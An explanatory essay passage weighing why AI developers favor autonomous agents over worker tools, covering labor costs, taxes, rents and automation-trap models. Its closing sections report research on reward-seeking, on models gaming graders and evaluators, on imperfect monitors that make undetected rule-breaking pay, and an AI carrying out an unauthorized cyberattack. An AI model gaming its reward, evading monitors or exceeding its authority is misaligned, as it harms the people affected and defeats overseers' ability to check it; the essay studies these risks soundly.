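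OpenAI adopted its aim before it had a significant business selling AI to employers. Drago points out in *Technocalvinism* that OpenAI's first donors had promised a billion dollars without expecting a return. This is good evidence that ambition came before any commercial interest in saving labor, at least at OpenAI. But the charter measures success by "economically valuable work", most of which employers pay people to do, so the founders may have had the value of labor in mind from the start.

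Labor costs could also have influenced which ambitions survived. Suppose ten groups start with different visions of AI, and investors put billions only into the one that might replace a large share of the world's payroll. High wages would then be the reason that vision came to dominate the field, even if its founders could truthfully say that wages never motivated them. This is plausible because investors talk about labor budgets, and developers depend on investors now that the best models cost far more to develop than donors could easily provide.

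OpenAI has since changed how it describes its aim. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, keeps the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but doesn't mention "highly autonomous systems", and puts more emphasis on giving users power to pursue their own goals. But OpenAI still plans to build an automated AI researcher, and its *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. A company that believes this would want research agents even if human researchers worked for free, because it could never hire enough of them.

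Some economists also think that ambition matters. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argued that automation is not inevitable. Acemoglu and Johnson attributed the shortage of AI that creates new work for people partly to the industry's priorities and past investments, and partly to market concentration. The summary also describes the AI community as "gripped by the ideological vision" of AGI. Acemoglu's emphasis on what researchers want is notable because his own models explain the direction of invention by what is profitable.

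### Why researchers test AI alone

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that researchers usually consider a problem solved when an AI system working alone does better than people. One reason is that it costs more to test how well a system helps people, because researchers have to get ethical approval, recruit participants and measure how each of them performs. They can test a system alone on a fixed set of questions as often as they like. Cheaper participants would reduce the difference in cost, but studies with people would still be slow.

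Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others, who found that making an AI system more accurate can make it work less well with people, because they struggle to predict its mistakes. Suppose one system reads 90% of a company's invoices correctly and fails only on handwritten ones, while another reads 93% correctly but fails at random. The second would rank higher on a leaderboard, but an accountant would probably prefer the first because she would know which invoices to check.

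Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that benchmarks favor agents, but they don't measure how much this affects what developers build. Researchers may also have designed these benchmarks because they already wanted autonomous AI. Some popular rankings do involve people. LMArena, for example, ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers.

The paper suggests a test that could help settle the question. Researchers would give real software problems to programmers alone, to AI alone, and to programmers who work alongside the AI or hand work back and forth with it. If a benchmark like this became popular and developers started building better tools without any change in wages, that would be strong evidence that research habits influence what they build.

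### Is full automation inevitable?

The founders of Mechanize, an AI start-up, think agents will replace human labor whatever anyone prefers. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi quotes the company's announcement that it would build virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between agents and tools a "false choice". They argue that developers can only decide whether to build agents themselves or wait for someone else to do it.

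The essay's main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to produce aluminum in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency and bureaucracies.

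Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that societies sometimes reject a technology, but argue that they do so only when they have a good substitute or lose little by waiting. Countries can do without nuclear power because they have other sources of energy. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage, so the fact that nobody has pursued it is weak evidence that societies would give up a more immediate one.

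Developers think agents' ability to work without a person present is too large an advantage to give up. Someone has to operate a vacuum cleaner, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms on their own.

This is partly an argument about labor costs, because the robots are only worth buying if cleaners are scarce or expensive. But if machines keep getting cheaper, low wages only delay automation. The founders of Mechanize and the economists who study induced innovation can therefore agree that wages affect when automation happens, but they disagree about whether wages, or anything else people can change, affect which technologies are eventually developed.

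Drago, who co-founded the AI company Workshop Labs, replies that societies with similar knowledge have often made different choices. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used wheels for transport. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and now it can. Drago hopes AI that helps workers could follow the same path, and thinks people should invest in it soon, while ordinary workers still have money to spend on it.

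Renewable energy is an encouraging example, but it succeeded because it became cheap and produces the same electricity as coal. A tool would similarly have to match an agent on cost and output, even though it also takes up a person's time. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit instead objects that determinists overlook the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating. If countries agreed to limit agents, each would have less reason to fear falling behind.

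Simultaneous discovery is also weak evidence that people facing different prices or laws would have invented the same thing. Hall and Héroult, who independently invented the same process for making aluminum, knew the same chemistry and had similar reasons to want the metal cheap. Their success shows only that one inventor can replace another under similar conditions.

Studies of wages and patents found that two political decisions, the end of the bracero program and Germany's Hartz reforms, changed what people invented, at least for a while. That counts against the essay's claim that technologies will arrive in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now".

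A determinist could answer that the same machines would have come eventually, but no evidence could disprove that claim unless it included a deadline. Drago makes a similar complaint about the idea of a decisive advantage, since a determinist can always say that a technology nobody developed wouldn't have provided one.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about when developers turn to agents, what work they choose, and how they respond to wages:

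| Explanation | When developers turn to agents | Work they choose first | If one occupation's pay rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor costs | When labor becomes expensive relative to computing | Work with a large wage bill | They put more effort into that occupation |
| Better training | When models can learn from long tasks | Work that a computer can check | Little changes |
| Ambition to build AGI | Before they have customers | Work that speeds up AI research | Little changes |
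| Research habits | When popular benchmarks test AI alone | Whatever those benchmarks cover | Little changes until the benchmarks do |
| Fixed course of technology | As soon as agents are possible | Whatever is feasible | Agents may arrive sooner |

Games are the clearest evidence that labor costs aren't the only cause. In the 2010s, researchers put a great deal of effort into systems that played Go, Atari games and Dota 2, although very few employers pay anyone to play them. Games are scored automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and beating a champion attracts attention. Labor costs can't explain much of this work, except through the distant prospect of using its methods to save on labor elsewhere.

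The later focus on software is less informative because nearly every explanation predicts it. Programmers are well paid, a computer can test their code, and better code helps AI companies do research. Management is more informative because few benchmarks cover it despite its large wage bill. This gap fits the explanations based on training and research habits better than the one based on labor costs, unless management is too hard to automate. Comparing occupations with different wage bills would distinguish these explanations only if computers could check the work equally easily.

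The timing of the growth in agent use is hard to interpret because the labor-cost argument is about wages relative to the price of AI performance. Agent use grew enormously from late 2025 while wages barely moved, which on its own would seem to favor the technical explanation. But the price of AI performance has fallen so fast that labor has become much more expensive by comparison. AI research caused much of that fall, so the fall isn't an independent test of what drives the research.

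A sudden shortage of computer chips would be a better test. If labor costs matter most, developers should lose interest first in agents for low-wage work, where higher computing costs would soon cancel out the savings on wages. If developers care mainly about reaching AGI, they should protect their research agents and cut back on other products, regardless of how much their customers' workers earn.

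China provides a rough test because programmers earn much less there than in the United States. Chinese companies such as Z.ai and MiniMax still build coding agents, but they also sell abroad and compete on many of the same benchmarks as American companies. They therefore have more reason to build agents than a company that sells only to low-wage employers.

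## Is the market biased toward replacing workers?

American firms probably replace workers somewhat more than is best for society, but nobody has measured how much this applies to AI agents. Some jobs pay people more than they could earn elsewhere, and the United States taxes labor more heavily than software. Both facts give firms a reason to replace workers even when the economy gains little or nothing.

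High wages can also be a good reason to automate. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $27 an hour, and an agent could do the same work for $24. If she could produce $27 an hour in another job, the economy gains $3 an hour when the agent takes over. But if her next-best job would produce only $20 an hour, the economy spends $24 on computing to free up $20 worth of work, a loss of $4. The insurer saves $3 an hour either way, so it buys the agent.

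A developer also has the same incentive in both cases, because the most it can charge depends on what the insurer saves. When workers are expensive because they are scarce, a shift of research toward agents is what induced innovation should produce. The shift becomes a bias toward automation when firms save more by replacing workers than the economy does.

### The argument for pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies invest too little in AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They sort technologies into five kinds:

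| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Could rise or fall |
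| New task-creating | Fiber optics | Rises | Rises |

Expertise-leveling technology lets people do work that used to require more expertise. Checking a patient's blood oxygen once took a phlebotomist, a lab technician, and a doctor or nurse. A medical technician with an oximeter can now do it alone, which is good for the medical technician but could reduce demand for the others.

Many AI tools belong in this category, so the economists don't consider them clearly good for workers. They imagine an assistant that helps aircraft mechanics diagnose faults but would also let novices compete with experienced mechanics. A system that trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft would be better for workers, because almost nobody does that job yet. A developer could therefore switch from agents to tools and still build little that counts as pro-worker.

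The economists give several reasons why companies might neglect pro-worker AI. Managers in conflict with a union may want to depend less on its members, and even without a union they may want to replace workers whose pay is higher than it needs to be. Developers build what those managers buy, and they already have expertise and customers in automation. Start-ups that hope to sell to the big AI companies tend to follow them. Finally, the economists blame the field's commitment to artificial general intelligence. In a 2019 article for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu and Restrepo had already argued that once automation pulls ahead, investing in it becomes more attractive than investing in the alternatives.

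The evidence that the market is biased toward replacing workers is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that firms aren't adopting pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". They write that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI work goes into automation, and they rely on anecdotes. In the abstract of their Hamilton Project version, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In their National Bureau of Economic Research version, they write only that the failures "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

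They also acknowledge that pro-worker AI might be infeasible or less profitable, but doubt that this is the full explanation. One of their reasons is that AI isn't reliable enough to do most expert work alone. That argument has weakened since February 2026, because OpenAI's agents now complete research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

Some of the problems the economists describe could correct themselves. If pro-worker tools would make buyers more money, developers can profit by selling them, and the economists think this might happen in the long run. Excessive pay and uneven taxes are more persistent, because replacing workers remains profitable for each firm even if everyone knows it leaves the economy worse off.

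### Jobs that pay more than they have to

In economics, a "rent" is the amount by which a job pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere. It might come from a union contract, a licensing rule that keeps competitors out, or an employer's decision to pay well so that people work hard. Extra pay for rare skills or dangerous work isn't a rent.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms tend to automate jobs with high rents. Imagine two clerks who do equally valuable work that is equally easy to automate. One earns $20 an hour and the other earns $27 because of a union contract. A firm with access to a $24 agent replaces only the clerk who earns $27, even though both could produce $20 an hour elsewhere. Automation is inefficient in this way whenever

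wage > cost of the machine > what the worker could produce elsewhere.

A cheaper agent can still be worth having. For the clerk who earns $27, the results per hour are:

| Agent's cost | Firm saves | Worker loses | Economy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | $3 | $7 | −$4 |
| $18 | $9 | $7 | $2 |
| $12 | $15 | $7 | $8 |

In a simplified version of their model, the effect on productivity is proportional to

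rπ − (r − 1),

where π is the share of the task's cost that the firm saves, and r is the job's pay divided by the worker's opportunity cost, meaning what her time is worth elsewhere. In the example r is 1.35, so the firm has to save more than 26% before the economy gains anything (0.35 ÷ 1.35 is about 0.26). The $24 agent saves only 11%.

Employers hire fewer people for jobs that pay $27 than they would at $20, so the economy already has too few people in those jobs. Automation then moves even more workers out of them and into jobs where an extra worker adds less. This is why the economy doesn't necessarily benefit when overpaid jobs disappear.

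A tool that helps people do tasks they keep has no such direct effect, because it doesn't move anyone out of a well-paid job. Rents therefore give firms an extra reason to prefer agents to tools. This should also push research toward agents, because a developer can charge for the rent an agent saves as well as for the genuine saving.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this effect in American data from 1980 to 2016. Within detailed demographic groups, automation reduced wages most for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's wages. The lowest-paid people in each group lost less, which makes sense if they had no rents to lose. Groups more exposed to automation also moved further out of jobs with signs of high rents, such as low quit rates. Low quit rates are a sign of rents because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere.

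On average, automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' opportunity cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60–90% of this gain, leaving a net increase of between 0.3% and 1.3%. Automation also explained 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups, with lost rents accounting for 10 of those 52 percentage points.

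These estimates depend on which jobs pay rents, which is hard to measure. A worker who earns more than others with the same education may have a skill that doesn't appear in the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for unpleasant working conditions and use several measures of rents, which helps, but some of the 35% could still be payment for skill.

They also assume that pay doesn't fall enough to save the job. If the clerk paid $27 could keep her job by accepting $23, the firm would have no reason to buy a $24 agent. Employers and unions sometimes make such deals, but pay can't have adjusted fully, since automation has pushed many people into jobs with lower rents.

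Rents probably matter for AI as well, because many of the professions that agents could take over require a license. An agent that drafts contracts saves a client any amount that licensing adds to a lawyer's fee by limiting competition. But the same rules may also stop the client from using the agent without a lawyer. In that case, licensing both raises the reward for automation and blocks it. The data end in 2016, before modern AI agents existed, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

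### Taxes on workers and taxes on software

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that taxes take 25.5–33.5% of what a firm pays for labor. For most workers, payroll taxes are 15.3% of salary and income tax is about another 10%. The estimate also counts part of the cost of benefits as a tax, because workers value a dollar spent on their benefits at only about 65 cents.

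The tax on returns from equipment and software was much lower, and it fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of an investment sooner. A firm that buys $1 million of software would rather deduct the full amount this year than over several years, because it gets the tax saving sooner.

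Congress made this treatment permanent in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) contains these estimates for new corporate investment, where a negative rate is a subsidy:

| Investment | Under the earlier 2025 rules | Under the new law |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
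| Training specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |

These figures come from a different method, so they aren't strictly comparable with the older ones, but the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on software is still large. The tax code taxes work heavily but training at a low rate, so it doesn't favor software over every kind of investment in people.

Most firms pay an AI company for usage rather than buying agents as they would machines, and they deduct the bill in the same year, just as they deduct wages. The new law therefore gives them little direct advantage from using agents. It helps mostly by reducing taxes on the AI company's own chips and research, which could lower prices. The larger advantage is that agents receive no wages subject to payroll or income tax.

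A tax gap causes too much automation only if it reduces employment. If every displaced worker found an equally valuable job, the economy would lose nothing. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly objects that the argument leaves out the productive work supermarket cashiers can do once machines take over the checkouts. The objection is fair for cashiers who find new jobs. But in the model by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, automation lowers the demand for labor, so people work less in total. Taxes and other frictions have already pushed employment too low, so a further fall harms the economy.

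"Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?" estimates in its baseline case that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Switching to them would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1% and raise employment by 4.02%. The overall benefit would be fairly small, equivalent to a 0.38% increase in consumption, because people would give up free time they value and firms would give up automation that saved some money.

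There is also evidence that cheaper equipment can create jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato on an earlier rule that let firms deduct investments faster. Employment rose by 2% in counties heavily exposed to the rule compared with less exposed ones, and wages didn't change. The Tax Foundation likewise argues that immediate deductions help businesses grow and hire. A firm that buys more machines may also expand, so a tax break for equipment doesn't necessarily destroy jobs. This is consistent with the argument about the tax gap. Acemoglu and colleagues claim only that cutting taxes on labor would have raised employment much more than the cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018.

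### When one firm's layoffs cost other firms customers

Even if wages and taxes were right, firms might automate too much because workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss in sales.

In one of their examples, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does a task for $30 and saves the firm $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from other sources, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by $35. If the industry has seven equal firms, the firm that automated the task loses only $5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $30.

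Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it. A firm that acts alone will automate a share of its tasks equal to

(s − ℓ/N) ÷ k,

where s is the saving per task, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per task, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximize their total profit, they would automate only (s − ℓ) ÷ k. With k at $100, the shares are:

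| Number of firms | Share each firm automates | Share that maximizes total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

With seven firms, automating 35% of tasks would raise profit by about $6.10 per job in the original workforce, while automating 65% would raise it by only about $1.60. Workers would also be worse off at 65%, because more of them would lose their jobs. Yet no firm gains by automating less on its own, even if it knows exactly what its rivals will do.

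Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem. A tax of $30 would make each of the seven firms take its rivals' losses into account and automate 35%. A tax on profits wouldn't help, because it takes the same fraction of profit however much a firm automates. Universal basic income would support people's spending but wouldn't make automation less profitable. Retraining would help by raising displaced workers' incomes. If they ended up earning more than before, automation would increase sales, and firms would automate too little.

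The size of the problem depends heavily on how much workers spend on their own industry's products. In the seven-firm example, they spend half their income on them, which is a lot for any one industry. Paralegals, for instance, spend almost nothing on corporate legal services. If workers spent 5% instead, the gap in the example would shrink from 30 percentage points to 3. The model is more plausible for the whole economy, but then owners' spending matters too. The basic version assumes that owners spend nothing on the products, and adding some of their spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

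In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) use a similar idea to explain how a region could get stuck with too much automation. Local service firms can keep a team of specialists who work with AI, or pay for AI to replace part of the team. With the full team, a firm keeps more of each dollar of sales but has to pay salaries even when business is slow.

Suppose a design studio with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar after paying for AI, while an automated studio keeps 60 cents. The full team costs $300,000 a year and the smaller one $200,000. Local demand depends on what other firms do, because their employees spend much of their pay nearby. The studio's annual profit might then be:

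| | Other firms keep their teams (studio's sales: $600,000) | Other firms automate (studio's sales: $400,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Studio keeps its team | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Studio automates | $160,000 | $40,000 |

The studio does best when it makes the same choice as the other firms. Profits are much higher when all the firms keep their teams, but once they have all automated, no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone. Firms' expectations about each other can therefore determine whether they all automate or all keep their teams.

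The two models imply different policies. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a tax would have to be lasting because firms always want to automate too much. In Banerjee and Wang's model, the government could charge automated firms a fee and give the money to firms that keep their teams. It could end the payments once the teams were back, because firms would then want to keep them.

Neither paper tests its model against data on AI. In the design-studio example, the trap exists because money leaves the region when firms pay an outside AI company. This is a reasonable worry for a small city, or for a country that imports all its AI. It is less of one for the United States as a whole, because much of what American firms spend on AI goes to other American companies, which pay workers and suppliers in the country.

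### Can a technology be pro-worker?

Gans argues that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. They define it as technology that expands what workers can do and makes their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and technology that gives more people an ability makes that ability less scarce. Education has the same effect. People who could read earned more when few others could, but hardly anyone considers universal schooling bad for workers.

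This is a strong objection to using the label to choose between technologies. An AI tutor that lets more people become competent accountants might lower existing accountants' pay while raising the pay of everyone who joins them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge such trade-offs, but their strict standard excludes many technologies that most workers would want.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy around it. Fertilizer makes farm workers more productive without taking over any of their tasks, but it reduces the need for farm labor because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines took over part of bank tellers' work, but they also led banks to open more branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone wasn't designed to replace tellers, but it hurt teller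 employment because customers could bank by phone and needed fewer branches.

Acemoglu and colleagues' own examples support this criticism. The U.S. patent office uses AI to help examiners find earlier inventions. The economists think this is probably pro-worker if examiners use the time saved to make better assessments, but not if they only work faster. They also compare an assistant that gives janitors advice with an app that Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in what the employer wants from it.

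Gans also complains that Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies without clearly identifying what the market gets wrong, whereas with fossil fuels, economists could point to pollution that nobody paid for. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, repeats this criticism and adds that government planners don't know enough to pick the right technologies. Railroads, for example, destroyed canal jobs but also created jobs running large companies, which few planners would have predicted.

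The complaint is fair for much of the list, including antitrust enforcement and more AI expertise in government. It is also fair for the claim about ideology, since a company can pursue an unpopular vision without harming anyone. But rents and taxes are specific failures of the kind Gans asks for, because both make firms pay more for labor than it costs society. One can accept that argument without deciding whether any particular technology is pro-worker. Tadepalli's objection doesn't defeat it either, because the argument depends on prices rather than on the technology's design.

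Tadepalli considers tax changes coherent but sees them as a way to share the gains from AI rather than to change AI itself. Tax changes might do more than that. If the estimates for the American tax code are right, better tax rates would slightly improve the economy as a whole as well as change how income is divided. And if developers respond to what buyers save, changing the cost of labor should also change what developers build.

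### Could taxes or grants redirect research?

Cutting taxes on labor is the simplest way to reduce the bias, because the government doesn't have to decide what counts as an agent. In the earlier example, the agent becomes cheaper than the tool when the accountant's time costs more than $34.50 an hour. If she takes home $28 an hour and taxes are 30% of her total cost, her employer pays $40 and chooses the agent. If taxes were 18% of her total cost and her take-home pay stayed the same, she would cost about $34 and her employer would choose the tool.

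For an accountant who takes home $70 an hour, the same tax cut would reduce the cost of hiring her from $100 an hour to about $85. The agent would still be much cheaper, but the most a developer could charge for it, beyond its computing costs, would fall from $262 to about $203 per return. The incentive to build the agent would be weaker but still substantial. In practice, part of the tax cut would probably go to workers as higher pay, so the effect would be smaller.

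It is also unclear how much research lower labor taxes would shift, because they reduce the value of saving time with tools as well as agents. In the machinery patents, the effects of equal changes in low-skill and high-skill wages nearly canceled out, so making all labor cheaper might do little to redirect inventors. A tax cut aimed at the workers agents could replace would be more effective, but the government would have to identify them.

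A tax on automation is more precise in theory, because it would stop automation that saves firms very little and leave the most useful kinds alone. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if other taxes stayed the same, the best rate would be about 10%. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%, and employment would rise by 1.14%. This tax wouldn't stop the insurer's $24 agent, which saves 11% but still makes the economy worse off. The estimate misses such cases because it doesn't allow for some jobs paying higher rents than others.

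An automation tax would be hard to apply to AI. Many products work as a tool or an agent depending on the user's settings, and a firm could avoid the tax by having an employee click "approve" on every action. A tax on computing would be easier to collect, but it would also make tools more expensive. It would even apply to agents that do work nobody was previously paid to do, such as the lawyer's script for finding missing clauses. Since the leading developers sell worldwide, a tax in one country would affect only part of the market they build for.

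Congress already subsidizes research heavily through the tax code, but the −47.2% tax rate applies equally to agents and tools. Favoring one would again raise the problem of telling them apart, this time before anyone has built the product.

The government can be more selective with grants. It spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider enough to make a difference. But that is too little to compete with AI companies on training models. Anthropic alone spent more than three times that annual amount on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026.

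But some neglected research is cheap by comparison. Researchers still don't know how to make people and AI work well together, and some combinations do worse than a person or an AI system alone. Grants could pay for studies of why this happens, or for benchmarks that measure how much a system helps its user. Developers could use the results at little cost. A benchmark also avoids Tadepalli's objection that nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker, because it only has to measure whether people do better work with the tool.

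Government purchasing could matter more than grants or general tax changes. Public insurance programs paid for $2.1 trillion of American health care in 2023, and governments fund 92% of school spending. Congress used this power in 2009, when it offered hospitals money to adopt electronic records and penalized those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all of them in less than a decade.

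Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, could similarly pay for treatment by nurse practitioners who use AI to do work that now requires a doctor. Developers would then have a reason to build AI tools for nurse practitioners, regardless of what nurses earned. The government would only need to specify the care it wanted and check that patients did well. But it couldn't guarantee the effect on jobs, since a tool that lets nurses treat more patients might reduce the demand for doctors.

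## Which risks grow if agents prevail, and which if tools do?

If agents prevail, the risks that grow most are harmful actions that nobody reviews in time, systems that pursue goals nobody intended, and people's gradual loss of influence over the economy and government. If tools prevail, the main worry is that people will accept bad advice and lose the skill to recognize it. That worry remains with agents, because someone usually has to check their work too. High labor costs increase the danger in both cases by making human checks expensive.

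| Risk | If agents prevail | If tools prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that do harm before anyone looks | Much greater | Smaller, if people really check |
| Unintended goals | Greater, because the system can act on them | Limited mostly to misleading advice |
| Many copies failing alike | Greater and faster | Present, but some users will notice |
| Loss of human influence | Greater | Slower, while people's work is still needed |
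| Over-reliance and loss of skill | Present | Present, and the main danger |
| Misuse | Greater, because agents also supply labor | Present |

### Mistakes that nobody sees in time

An agent's mistake may do harm before a person can catch it, whereas a tool's mistake has to go through a person first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside program. If a chatbot had only suggested sending the image, the user could have refused.

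Suppose an AI system misreads one invoice in 1,000, and a company receives 50,000 invoices a week. An agent that pays the invoices itself makes 50 wrong payments a week. If the system only drafts the payments and a clerk catches 80% of the errors, ten get through. If the clerk approves everything unread, all 50 do. Lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot invented, even though they could have looked the cases up.

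Adding more agents doesn't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose three agents review each loan application, and each misses 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of frauds get past all three. If they run on the same model and miss the same cases, 10% get through. The safety report warns about such correlated failures but says there is little evidence of them in real use so far. Tools can also give thousands of people the same wrong answer, although users who know the subject may catch it.

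Agents have become much more reliable on long tasks since the report came out in February 2026. That reduces errors on any given task, but it also encourages people to give agents longer and more consequential ones.

### How training can produce unintended goals

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, and an agent may learn something other than what its developer wanted. The safety report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

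In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, two problems that people often confuse. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking is when a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. Reward-seeking is hard to see because the model may behave well as long as it expects good behavior to earn the higher score.

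Reward-seeking could spread in training even if it starts rare. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share rises to about 13% after one round (0.08 ÷ 0.62) and keeps growing. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this kind of selection on small language models and found that traits that accompanied high reward became more common even when they didn't cause it. A trait that never appeared in the model's attempts couldn't spread.

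Varied training may favor reward-seeking. If spreadsheets are one task in a thousand, a trick that works only on spreadsheets gets little practice, but working out what the grader rewards could help with all thousand. In *Physics of RL*'s simplified mathematical model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over. The model assumes that reward-seeking improves scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do, which nobody has established for the largest models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking.

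If that is right, developers that want to replace many kinds of expensive labor may produce reward-seekers, because they have to train their agents on many kinds of work.

Reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same approach on Olmo 3, a model whose training stages are openly published, and didn't find the effect.

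Penalties for bad behavior help only if the behavior is detected. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes training in which a model earns points for completing its task and loses points when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose the model gains 10 points by breaking the rule and loses 50 if caught. It then scores higher on average by breaking the rule whenever the monitor catches fewer than one violation in five. Baum uses this incentive to explain an incident in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack involving the AI company Hugging Face, despite apparently understanding its safety instructions.

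Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers reward-seekers easier to defend against than AI systems that secretly pursue a long-term plan. A reward-seeker generally cares only about the score for what it is doing now, so its copies have no shared goal to cooperate on. Redwood still expects an enormous risk of losing control of reward-seekers that are far more capable than people.

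Tools can have the same flaw, since developers often build them on the same models. The safety report describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at being correct. A tool like that could mislead its users, but a person would still have to act on the advice. The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access and what it can do without permission.

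### Losing influence without a takeover

Even agents that do exactly what their owners want could leave most people worse off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. Workers can strike, and they spend what they earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labor has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. If agents did most of the work, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

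This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers even more dependent on AI. Companies that profit from the change can use the money to influence the laws that might have slowed it. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in how the economy uses its resources. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

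The central question is whether votes and property can protect people whose work nobody needs. Retired people keep a lot of political influence without working, which is encouraging, but they live in societies that still depend on workers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who lost their jobs might well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters have to act while they still have the power to succeed.

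So far, AI has reduced hiring far more than it has caused layoffs, and this falls far short of disempowerment. Tools would probably slow disempowerment by keeping some people necessary. But if a tool lets two people do the work of ten, the other eight lose their bargaining power just as they would if an agent replaced them. This risk depends on how much labor AI replaces, and high wages encourage replacement, so they increase this risk more directly than they increase the others.

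### When the person in charge is the weak point

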